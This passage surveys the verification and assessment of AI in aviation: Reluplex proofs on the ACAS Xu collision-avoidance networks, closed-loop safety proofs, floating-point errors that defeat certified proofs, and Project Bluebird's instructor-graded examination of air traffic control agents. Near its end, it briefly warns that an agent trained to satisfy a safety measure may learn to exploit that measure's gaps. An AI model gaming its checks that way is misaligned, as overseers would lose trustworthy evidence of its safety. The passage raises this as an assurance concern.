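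ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I* sets minimum performance standards for it. The table for its horizontal turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a version with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The operational system still relies on certified tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

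The system picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,300 adjustable numbers, which is very small by current standards.

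The example became popular because the networks are small, every input has a physical meaning, and a wrong answer could cause a collision. EASA's MLEAP project also chose ACAS Xu as one of its three use cases, along with speech recognition in air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance.

### One requirement written as a region of inputs

To prove something about a network, engineers have to state it as a region of inputs and a required output. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder close ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its region contains every combination of these values:

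- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of 3.10 to 3.14 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- an own speed of 980 to 1,200 feet per second (581 to 711 knots);
- an intruder speed of 960 to 1,200 feet per second (569 to 711 knots).

The required output is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn.

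With this approach, the scope is the whole region, so nobody has to argue that an aircraft at 1,651 feet resembles one tested at 1,650. The acceptance criterion is whether the statement is true, with no error rate or confidence level. The statistical tests described for the braking system, by contrast, can show only that failures are rare.

### How a solver covers every case

Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is linear, so the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities, can check whether a property holds for that combination.

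Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and two units. The first unit receives the input, the second receives the input with its sign reversed, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but by its own equations an input of −0.5 gives 0.5.)

Suppose the output must stay below 1.5 for every input from −1 to 1. The solver looks for a violation in each of the four cases.

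| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that fit the case | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the requirement holds for all infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.5, the first case would provide a counterexample, such as an input of 0.7.

Two units give four cases, but 300 units give 2 to the power of 300, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, postpones splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. It stores each unit's input and output separately and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent.

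Suppose Reluplex must find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5, so the first unit has to pass on 0.5. That unit must then receive 0.5, which makes the input 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly passes on zero, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any unit into cases.

Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the range of values that each unit can take. If the input in the example had to lie between 0.2 and 1, the first unit would always be on and the second always off. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

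Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Which properties held

The ten full properties were much harder. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

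| Property | Held | Failed | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead and moving away: advise a turn | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
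| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

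Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and five did not finish. After an unfinished check, the assessor still doesn't know whether the property holds. Reluplex could not prove or disprove Property 7, the only property whose region covers the full range of distances, angles and speeds.

Proofs over larger input regions generally take longer. Katz and colleagues also checked, at five chosen points, whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

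The failure of property 8 was useful because it confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but they found the requirement to be wrong only after the networks had failed it. An authority would want to know who may excuse a failure, and on what grounds.

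### Someone still has to choose the properties

Property 3 held for all 42 networks tested, but this is very little evidence of safety, because it shows only that the networks behave sensibly when it is too late to keep the aircraft apart. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. If both are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

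The region is also narrower than its description suggests. Angles run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, so an almost opposite heading can be either just below 3.14 or just above −3.14. Property 3 includes only the headings just below 3.14. Because a trained network may treat left and right differently, the proof doesn't cover the mirror-image encounters. The region makes up about one part in 40 million of the network's input range. A proof can therefore be complete and still cover very little of that range, though this fraction doesn't measure how often such encounters occur.

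Instead of choosing properties one by one, a developer could require the network to agree with the lookup table everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that combines the network with the table so that the result is provably correct. The design divides the input range into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network could give in each box is consistent with the table. In the paper's trial on a vertical collision avoidance system, the table still dominated the combination, which presumably limits how much memory the network can save. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table is safe.

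Boniol and colleagues compress the table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches, and it gives exactly the same answers as the table. To verify a property, a program checks whether any combination of inputs violates it, and produces an example if one does. If the diagram saves enough memory, it is the better option for a certified system because it removes the opacity instead of trying to compensate for it. Most machine-learning tools in air traffic management can't use this method because there is no table of correct answers to compress.

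Solvers have meanwhile moved on to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends Reluplex to convolutional networks like the taxiway sign detector.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single decision, but the system gives a new advisory every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the inputs to the next decision. A proof that covers a whole encounter has to include the movement of the aircraft as well as the network, which is called closed-loop verification. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 networks never let two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height.

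They made favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the inputs to a grid before the network received them, which left a finite number of possible inputs. A computer can then run the network on each one that needs checking. This works for a network of any size or type.

The proof runs backwards from a collision:

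1. Divide all possible near-collisions into groups, by positions, speeds, headings, the last advisory and whether the height difference is changing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep the ones in which they would really have given the advisory that leads to the near-collision.
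4. Repeat until no situations are left, which proves that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where an encounter begins.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters without the rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and its direction as measured from the aircraft jumped from −3.14 to 3.14 radians. Both values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of the input range. A reviewer of conventional code would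 know to look for this kind of fault.

Bak and Tran could prove safety for the full range of intruder speeds only after restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots). The proof covered 3.7 million groups in 32 minutes. Those speeds are faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proven range would be useless to most unmanned aircraft. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to install that version. It also checks the distance only once a second, but aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second.

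The method is nevertheless much faster than earlier ones. A previous study of a simpler system, with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, or about a hundredth of what the earlier study used.

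### Why simulation had missed the problem

The developers originally evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size, under the assumptions of their proof and with random starting conditions. Batches contained an average of 17 unsafe encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same height and 0.07 when the height difference was changing.

At that rate, a team that ran one batch of the second kind would have a 93% chance of seeing no unsafe encounters. If it saw none, it could use the zero-failure rule to report with 95% confidence that fewer than 2 encounters in a million were unsafe. Both this report and the proof that unsafe encounters exist would be correct, because the simulation estimates how often the system fails for a given mix of encounters, while the proof establishes whether it can fail at all.

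Developers usually judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause near-collisions that would not have happened without it. But requiring a system to prevent every near-collision is too strict for general use, because no system can guarantee escape from a faster aircraft that deliberately gives chase. A provider could set a statistical limit on total risk and also require a proof that the system never makes a safe encounter with a straight-flying intruder unsafe. The encounter in which the network turned the aircraft back into danger would violate the second requirement.

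### Rounding can break a proof

Proofs usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. With four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 leaves zero. Subtracting 1,000 before adding 0.4 leaves 0.4. Different software adds the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two computers. If two advisories have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the system selects.

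In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They took image classifiers for which a verifier had certified that no small change to a given image would alter the answer. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a small change that altered the answer anyway. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five software implementations, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases. Failures ranged from eight of 64 images on the best implementation to 32 on the worst.

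These failures came from a deliberate search at the edge of what the verifier had certified, so they don't show how often rounding would matter in ordinary use. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found violations for unaltered test images, which makes the problem harder to dismiss as artificial. For a collision avoidance network, the risk would be greatest where two advisories have nearly the same score.

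Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their own solver, Reluplex, also has this weakness. It uses rounded arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. It regularly checks the accumulated error and corrects it when it exceeds one in a million, but this does not guarantee a correct result.

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a margin, for example by proving the property for a slightly larger region than necessary, guarantees nothing unless someone has calculated how large the rounding error can be, both in the verifier and in the deployed software. They suggest designing the network so that all its values are multiples of a fixed step large enough to absorb the error. Otherwise, a proof is valid only for implementations whose rounding it takes into account. This is another reason to verify the converted model again, as EASA requires.

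### Why images and speech are harder

Engineers can write "an intruder close ahead" as a few inequalities on the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Nobody can do this for "a picture of a 'No Entry' sign", because no set of brightness ranges for the pixels includes all such pictures and excludes everything else. Speech is hard to specify for the same reason, since one instruction can produce many different sound waves.

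Researchers therefore usually prove the weaker property that the network's answer stays the same for every image very close to a particular one. This covers faint noise but not a different viewing angle or low sun, which can change most of the pixels at once. The assessor also has to go back to sampling, because someone has to choose the images around which to prove stability.

Even these proofs are difficult. The networks that Jia and Rinard used were trained to resist small changes and worked on images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. On the harder image set, of colour photographs, the verifier could show that the network's answer was correct and stable for only 45% of the test images, even with changes limited to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

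In air traffic management, proof is therefore most promising for tools that take only a few measurements as input. The Zurich conflict detector sometimes predicted negative distances. Its decision trees divide the inputs into a finite number of regions, so a solver could in principle determine whether any permitted input produces a negative result. A developer of a landing-spacing tool could try to prove that the buffer never falls below a stated minimum. Neither proof would show that the predictions are accurate, and the provider would still need recorded traffic to test that.

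### What regulators expect from proof

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). They concluded that formal methods can help show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended, all of which bear on important objectives in EASA's guidance. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. Engineers might prove that a small error in a sensor reading never changes such a network's estimate by more than a stated amount.

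The project did not recommend a particular tool. EASA says the methods need further development before they can handle larger models and models with many inputs. An applicant can therefore offer a proof as evidence for some objectives, but may not be able to produce one for a camera or speech system.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA report published in June 2026, reviews verification and validation methods, based on work done from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and how people work with AI. The project also assessed run-time assurance, which includes arrangements like the fallback for landing spacing.

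A month later, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by GE researchers that does not represent FAA policy. It argues that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses. The report assumes the strictest assurance level for a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to align an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown.

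The safety argument uses three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means that the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm. A proof like those for ACAS Xu mainly supports correctness. The 42 successful proofs of ACAS Xu property 3 would contribute little to intent, because a turn advised less than a second before two aircraft meet does not meet users' needs.

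## AI controllers judged by the examination for human trainees

A formal proof needs an exact written requirement, and nobody has written one for good air traffic control. Training colleges judge trainees by having instructors watch them work. Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has adapted one college's examination to test computer programs that control traffic. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*.

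The programs, which the project calls agents, do the work of an en-route controller. They tell aircraft when to turn, climb and descend, so that the aircraft stay apart and leave the sector at the agreed place and height. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the examination, called Machine Basic Training, and the results of the first two agents to take it. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets written constraints. Because neither agent is an opaque model, the trials test the examination itself, and how well it would work on an opaque model is not yet known.

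### A scope taken from the training rules

NATS starts its new en-route trainees on a five-month course called Area Basic. Besides classroom study, they work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector designed to be difficult, while staff play the pilots over a voice link. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors, which include attitude and resilience.

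The course has a legal basis in UK Regulation 2015/340. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sorts the legal requirements by type of control, and an internal NATS index links each requirement to the teaching and tests that cover it. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 objectives that the college tests in practical exercises. They left out subjects such as aviation law, on which trainees take written or oral exams. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped turn the objectives into more detailed behaviours, many from an ICAO manual, and decide which of these behaviours a machine should have to show.

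| Competency | In scope | Partly in scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 39 | 3 | 22 |

The 39 behaviours in scope are not the same as the 39 training objectives. The list excludes human factors, which the team has left for later work.

The workshops tried to keep the scope broad while removing anything that complicated the engineering without belonging to the core task. This is reasonable for research, but a safety assessor would ask which omissions could hide a hazard. One possibility is checking pilots' readbacks, which is out of scope because the agents send their instructions as data. Another is the limit of the radio channel, since a human controller can speak to only one aircraft at a time, whereas the simulator lets an agent instruct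 several at once. If each instruction and readback took ten seconds (an invented figure), the sixth aircraft in a queue would wait 50 seconds and, at 480 knots, fly nearly 7 nautical miles in that time. An agent that passed in the simulator might therefore fail if it had to instruct aircraft one at a time.

Wind is only partly in scope, because the team can switch it off if an agent can't handle it. The examiners would not do this for a trainee, so a published grade should come with a note of whether the wind was on.

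### A verdict without a pass mark

Agents may practise on the college's training exercises without limit. The examination uses three other 30-minute exercises, which the team hides from the agents just as the college hides them from trainees. An instructor watches each run and writes a report grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then uses all the reports to rate each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

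No rule converts the grades into a pass or fail. The college expects trainees to get mostly full marks, and the assessor looks into every lower grade. Small isolated errors seldom lead to a fail, but repeated errors or a flaw in technique may. A single safety error often lowers a grade severely.

An acceptance criterion should be set before the test, but here only part of it is. The college settles the exercises, competencies and grades in advance, but the assessor decides afterwards how many errors are too many. This lets the assessor distinguish a slip from a bad habit, which a count of errors can't do. However, a developer can't tell beforehand what performance will pass, and a second assessor might tolerate a different number of errors. The European rules require specific and verifiable safety criteria, so a provider could offer the assessor's verdict as evidence but would have trouble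 using it as the criterion.

### How far the examiners agree

Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors grade consistently. They replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently.

The trial measured agreement among instructors partly with Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same runs 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, rho is 0.6. In the trial, the mean across pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole panel on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This second figure adds little evidence, because without tied grades the mean rho for m instructors equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which gives 0.58 for seven instructors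 and 0.59 for eight.

The team repeatedly shuffled each scenario's grades to see whether chance could explain the agreement. The real grades agreed far more than the shuffled ones, but this shows only that the instructors were not grading at random. At a rho of about 0.6, two instructors will quite often disagree about which of two runs was better. Averaging several instructors' grades would make them more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three instructors' grades would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of three others'.

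Similar rankings also don't guarantee similar verdicts. If one instructor graded every run one level lower than another, their rankings would match perfectly, but the stricter one might fail a candidate whom the other would pass. The team reports similar results from a measure that detects such differences, but this check covered only the instructors' grades. One assessor gives the final verdict, and the team does not report having a second one judge the same reports.

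The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This was worth checking because machine behaviour might have confused them. The similar consistency shows that they apply the same standard to both, but a grade may still predict a machine's later performance less well than a person's.

### Results in January and August 2025

| Agent and trial | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
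|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon passed on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on its search. Its flight paths were efficient but looked less like the techniques the college teaches. Hawk got higher grades for controlling, but three of its aircraft missed their exit levels, and the assessor found its plans short-term. The developers then changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level and the assessor saw consistent forward planning.

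The project team wrote in the magazine of CANSO, the trade association of air traffic providers, that both agents had failed the first test but that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim". The team blamed one agent's result on a lack of processing power, not on its logic. An operational system also has to answer in time, so the examination was right to count this against the agent.

The improvement in Hawk's grades is weaker evidence than it looks. The published account describes only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones twice. Between attempts, its developers read detailed reports on its mistakes, which gave them some knowledge of the exercises even though the agent still had no access to them. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) count 12 versions at the college and want agents tested on all of them.

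Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk's August result as close to a pass. Hawk lacked only one of the required competencies, but that one was safety. Even a trainee who passes Area Basic is far from a licence, since the course leads only to more advanced training.

### Observed and ensured separation

Neither agent lost separation in the examination, but the assessor failed both on safety. The summary for Hawk lists one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation", and the other summary mentions multiple situations in which Falcon did not ensure safety.

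The college teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet, and another at 26,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000. In three minutes they will be within 5 nautical miles of each other. If the second aircraft climbs at the expected 2,000 feet a minute, it will by then be at 32,000 feet, safely above the first. A controller who clears it straight to 34,000 feet will probably see no loss of separation. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it will be at 30,500 feet, just 500 feet above the other. A careful controller clears it to 29,000 feet first and lets it continue once the two have passed, so that they stay separated even if it climbs slowly or a radio fails.

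If the aircraft climbs as expected, both controllers get a perfect score on a count of lost separations. An instructor would fail the first controller, because the outcome depended on a climb rate that the controller could not guarantee. Hawk's unsafe clearance seems to have been similar, since the assessor noted that Hawk added headings only afterwards. If the radio had failed before Hawk added them, the aircraft would have continued towards each other.

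This standard also gives examiners more information from a short test. By the zero-failure rule used for the braking system, three exercises without a loss of separation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of such exercises would contain one. Six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes, about one every 15 minutes, show a problem that the absence of losses does not. Unsafe instructions are much more common than the losses they might cause, so examiners can find them in far fewer exercises.

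An instructor can calculate some of this instead of judging it by eye. Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" measure that projects the aircraft forward with wide allowances for uncertainty and checks whether they would stay separated without further instructions. In the climbing example, it would flag the first clearance as soon as the controller gave it. The result depends on the allowances, though. The clearance would pass if the lower limit for the climb were 1,800 feet a minute, but not if it were 1,500. Someone has to choose that limit, ideally from records of how slowly such aircraft climb.

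### The simulator as part of the evidence

A grade also depends on whether the simulated aircraft behave as the exercise designers intended. The college designs each conflict by hand, and an aircraft that climbs faster than planned could remove a conflict or create another. The agents took the examination in BluebirdDT, a digital twin, which is a simulation built from a real system's data that can take in new data from that system. For the examination, BluebirdDT imitates the aircraft model in the college's simulator.

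To check how closely BluebirdDT imitates the college simulator, the team took the instructions that trainees had given in the simulator, repeated them in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths. College instructors suggested limits of 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, because they thought smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts. Each limit is half the required separation.

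| Examination exercise | Runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

Staying within the limits would not guarantee that an exercise kept its planned conflicts. If two aircraft were each off by 2.5 nautical miles in opposite directions, a pass planned at 4 nautical miles could become one at 9, and the conflict would disappear. The small average errors are more reassuring, as is the team's manual check, which found that the aircraft outside the limits did not add or remove conflicts. For the 31 practice exercises, Pepper and colleagues report only each exercise's average error, which is well within the limits, but a few aircraft could still be badly simulated.

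The comparison used trainees' instructions and excluded aircraft given kinds of instruction that the agents don't use. Falcon chooses flight paths that trainees would not. The simulator may reproduce those paths just as well, but the comparison doesn't show that it does.

Even a perfect copy of the college simulator would leave out the uncertainty of real flight. Keane and colleagues note that the college simulations have no unknowns such as an aircraft's weight, so a single prediction can hold for a whole flight. This makes it easier for an agent with a good prediction model to avoid losing separation, which is another reason not to rely on the number of separation losses. Human trainees also practise on predictable aircraft, but their instructors insist that they allow for unpredictable ones. Pepper and colleagues warn that a learned agent trained this way may come to depend on exact predictions.

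For real airspace, the twin therefore has a second model, which draws climb rates and speeds at random from patterns in past flights. Pepper and colleagues compared this model, in its single-prediction mode, with BADA, the standard EUROCONTROL aircraft model, on descending Boeing 737-800s. Its average error in descent rate was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. An error of 566 feet a minute, if sustained, would use up the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum in under two minutes. The test week began on 1 July 2019, within the July to September period that Keane and colleagues give for the model's training data. Neither paper says that the team kept that week's flights out of the training, so the improvement on new data may be smaller.

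Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for the twin, similar to a safety case but limited to accuracy and fidelity. Its four parts cover the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths and the connection to the agents. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and the case sets out the evidence they still need.

It also shows that a simulator needs its own pass marks. Single predictions have to beat BADA, but no such benchmark exists for random predictions, so the team has set no threshold and first checks whether the simulated and real distributions look alike. For the time a 737-800 takes to descend, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.158. This means that at some elapsed time, the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points between simulation and reality. Nobody has established whether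 this is close enough to examine a controller. One test would be to grade the same agent with the simulated times and the real ones and see whether the verdict changed.

### Why the project wants human judges

Carvell and colleagues argue that research on automated control has progressed slowly partly because researchers simplify the task to suit their methods. Many studies leave out climbs and descents, or count only losses of separation. An agent can then score well on a task that controllers would not recognise as their job. The college course is simpler than real operations but still combines the essential parts of the job.

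Pepper and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet quantify good controlling. A controller has to balance safety, efficiency and order, and the right balance depends on the traffic. They add that neither formal methods nor large numbers of generated scenarios can capture the judgements that trained controllers make in each situation. Written reports also help developers improve the system. Hawk's developers learned from the assessor's comments that it should position aircraft earlier, which they could not have learned from a score of, say, 60% for planning.

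These arguments support using expert judgement, but not alone. The finding about ensured separation came from instructors, but it is among the easier parts of their judgement to calculate. The project intends to develop numerical measures and test them against the experts' verdicts. Where measures exist, Keane and colleagues propose that an agent should never lose separation and should otherwise match experienced controllers in a statistical test. Such a test needs a stated margin for how far the agent may differ from the controllers, because in a handful of exercises even a much worse agent might show no statistically significant difference, and a team could mistake that for equality.

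### What an examiner can infer from three exercises

Human trainees also take only three exercises, but their examiners can rely on what they already know about people. A trainee who separates two crossing aircraft at 30,000 feet can almost certainly do it at 31,000. Instructors have seen many trainees and know which weaknesses tend to occur together. Trainees who pass also get more training before they control real traffic alone.

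An opaque model gives instructors no such basis for predicting how it will handle encounters they haven't seen. The ACAS Xu networks handled most encounters well, but in one they abruptly reversed a turn when the intruder passed directly behind. An instructor who had watched three good encounters would have had no reason to expect this.

Familiar technique is a particularly poor guide to an AI controller's competence. When a trainee turns one aircraft behind another in the way the college teaches, the instructor can reasonably infer that the trainee has understood the conflict. Keane and colleagues mention a learned agent whose training includes imitating recorded behaviour. Such an agent may make the same turn because its training data contained similar ones, and might make it where it does not work. An examiner would tend to overrate the agent for its familiar technique.

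The objection is weaker for the agents examined so far. If Hawk gives an unsafe clearance, its developers can find the rule responsible and work out where else it would apply. Falcon's constraints are also readable, but its search involves random choices, so repeating an exercise may produce a different plan. An examination combined with a review of the rules could be good evidence about Hawk. Validating a learned agent would depend more on the examination, and three exercises are too few for that.

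Examiners can, however, test an AI controller in ways that they can't test a person. A trainee who repeated an exercise 1,000 times would memorise it, but a model that is no longer being trained would retain nothing from earlier attempts. Examiners could therefore change one exercise slightly each time, such as by delaying an aircraft by 20 seconds or replacing an Airbus with a Boeing, and look for sudden changes in the agent's decisions. This would test whether its skill carries over to similar exercises, which examiners take for granted in people.

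Instructors' time limits this kind of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of an agent's exercises contains an unsafe instruction would take about 3,000 exercises without one. BluebirdDT runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so it could simulate these 1,500 hours of traffic in 30 hours, but an instructor would need most of a working year to watch them. The obvious compromise is to screen all the runs with the technical safety measure and have instructors grade those it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how often the measure misses something. It would have to come from new runs each time, because training an agent to satisfy the measure may also teach it to exploit the measure's gaps.

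### Learned agents and later trials

Pepper and colleagues report that the project has produced five mature agents, using approaches that include reinforcement learning, which they class as a black-box method. Only Hawk and Falcon have published grades.

In January 2026, the learned agent was much less advanced than either. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to steer one or two aircraft through a simplified sector. The networks learned by trial and error to choose small steps, such as a turn of 10 degrees, and a separate program combined repeated steps into one instruction. In the hardest task, two Boeing 757s at the same height had to follow their routes without coming within 5 nautical miles of each other.

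The training did not wait for a loss of separation before penalising the network. If the aircraft are d nautical miles apart and their predicted closest distance is s, the penalty for d below 150 is

(1 − d/150) × e^(−(s/5)²)

When two aircraft are 50 miles apart, the penalty is 0.01 if they are predicted to pass 10 miles from each other, 0.25 if they are predicted to pass at 5 miles, and 0.67 if they are predicted to collide. This scoring brings the training closer to the college's idea of safety. But the formula uses a single prediction, whereas an instructor would also ask what happens if that prediction is wrong.

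In 100 test runs with two aircraft in level flight, the agent lost separation once. A version that chose from 37 possible actions instead of five lost it nine times. One loss in 100 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the rate of loss per run. The five-action version also gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 41 per aircraft, whereas the study's definition of success allows fewer than 30, and an instructor would be unlikely to rate such control satisfactory.

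The network has only ten inputs and 128 units in its hidden layers, so it is smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, and the solvers used on those could probably prove some properties of its individual decisions. The direction of the other aircraft is one input that should be checked this way, because the network receives it as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and an aircraft directly behind can appear at either end of the range, as in the ACAS Xu encounter. The method would be harder to apply to a busy sector, since with four inputs for each aircraft and two for each pair, 20 aircraft would need 460 inputs.

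Another group in the project avoided learned policies because they are opaque and hard to verify. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based agent meant to simulate each plan before acting on it. The simulations include changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact, so Mallard checks for something very close to ensured separation. If it finds no safe plan, it moves the aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a person. The group had tried Mallard on only a few of the college's exercises and had yet to give it the full examination.

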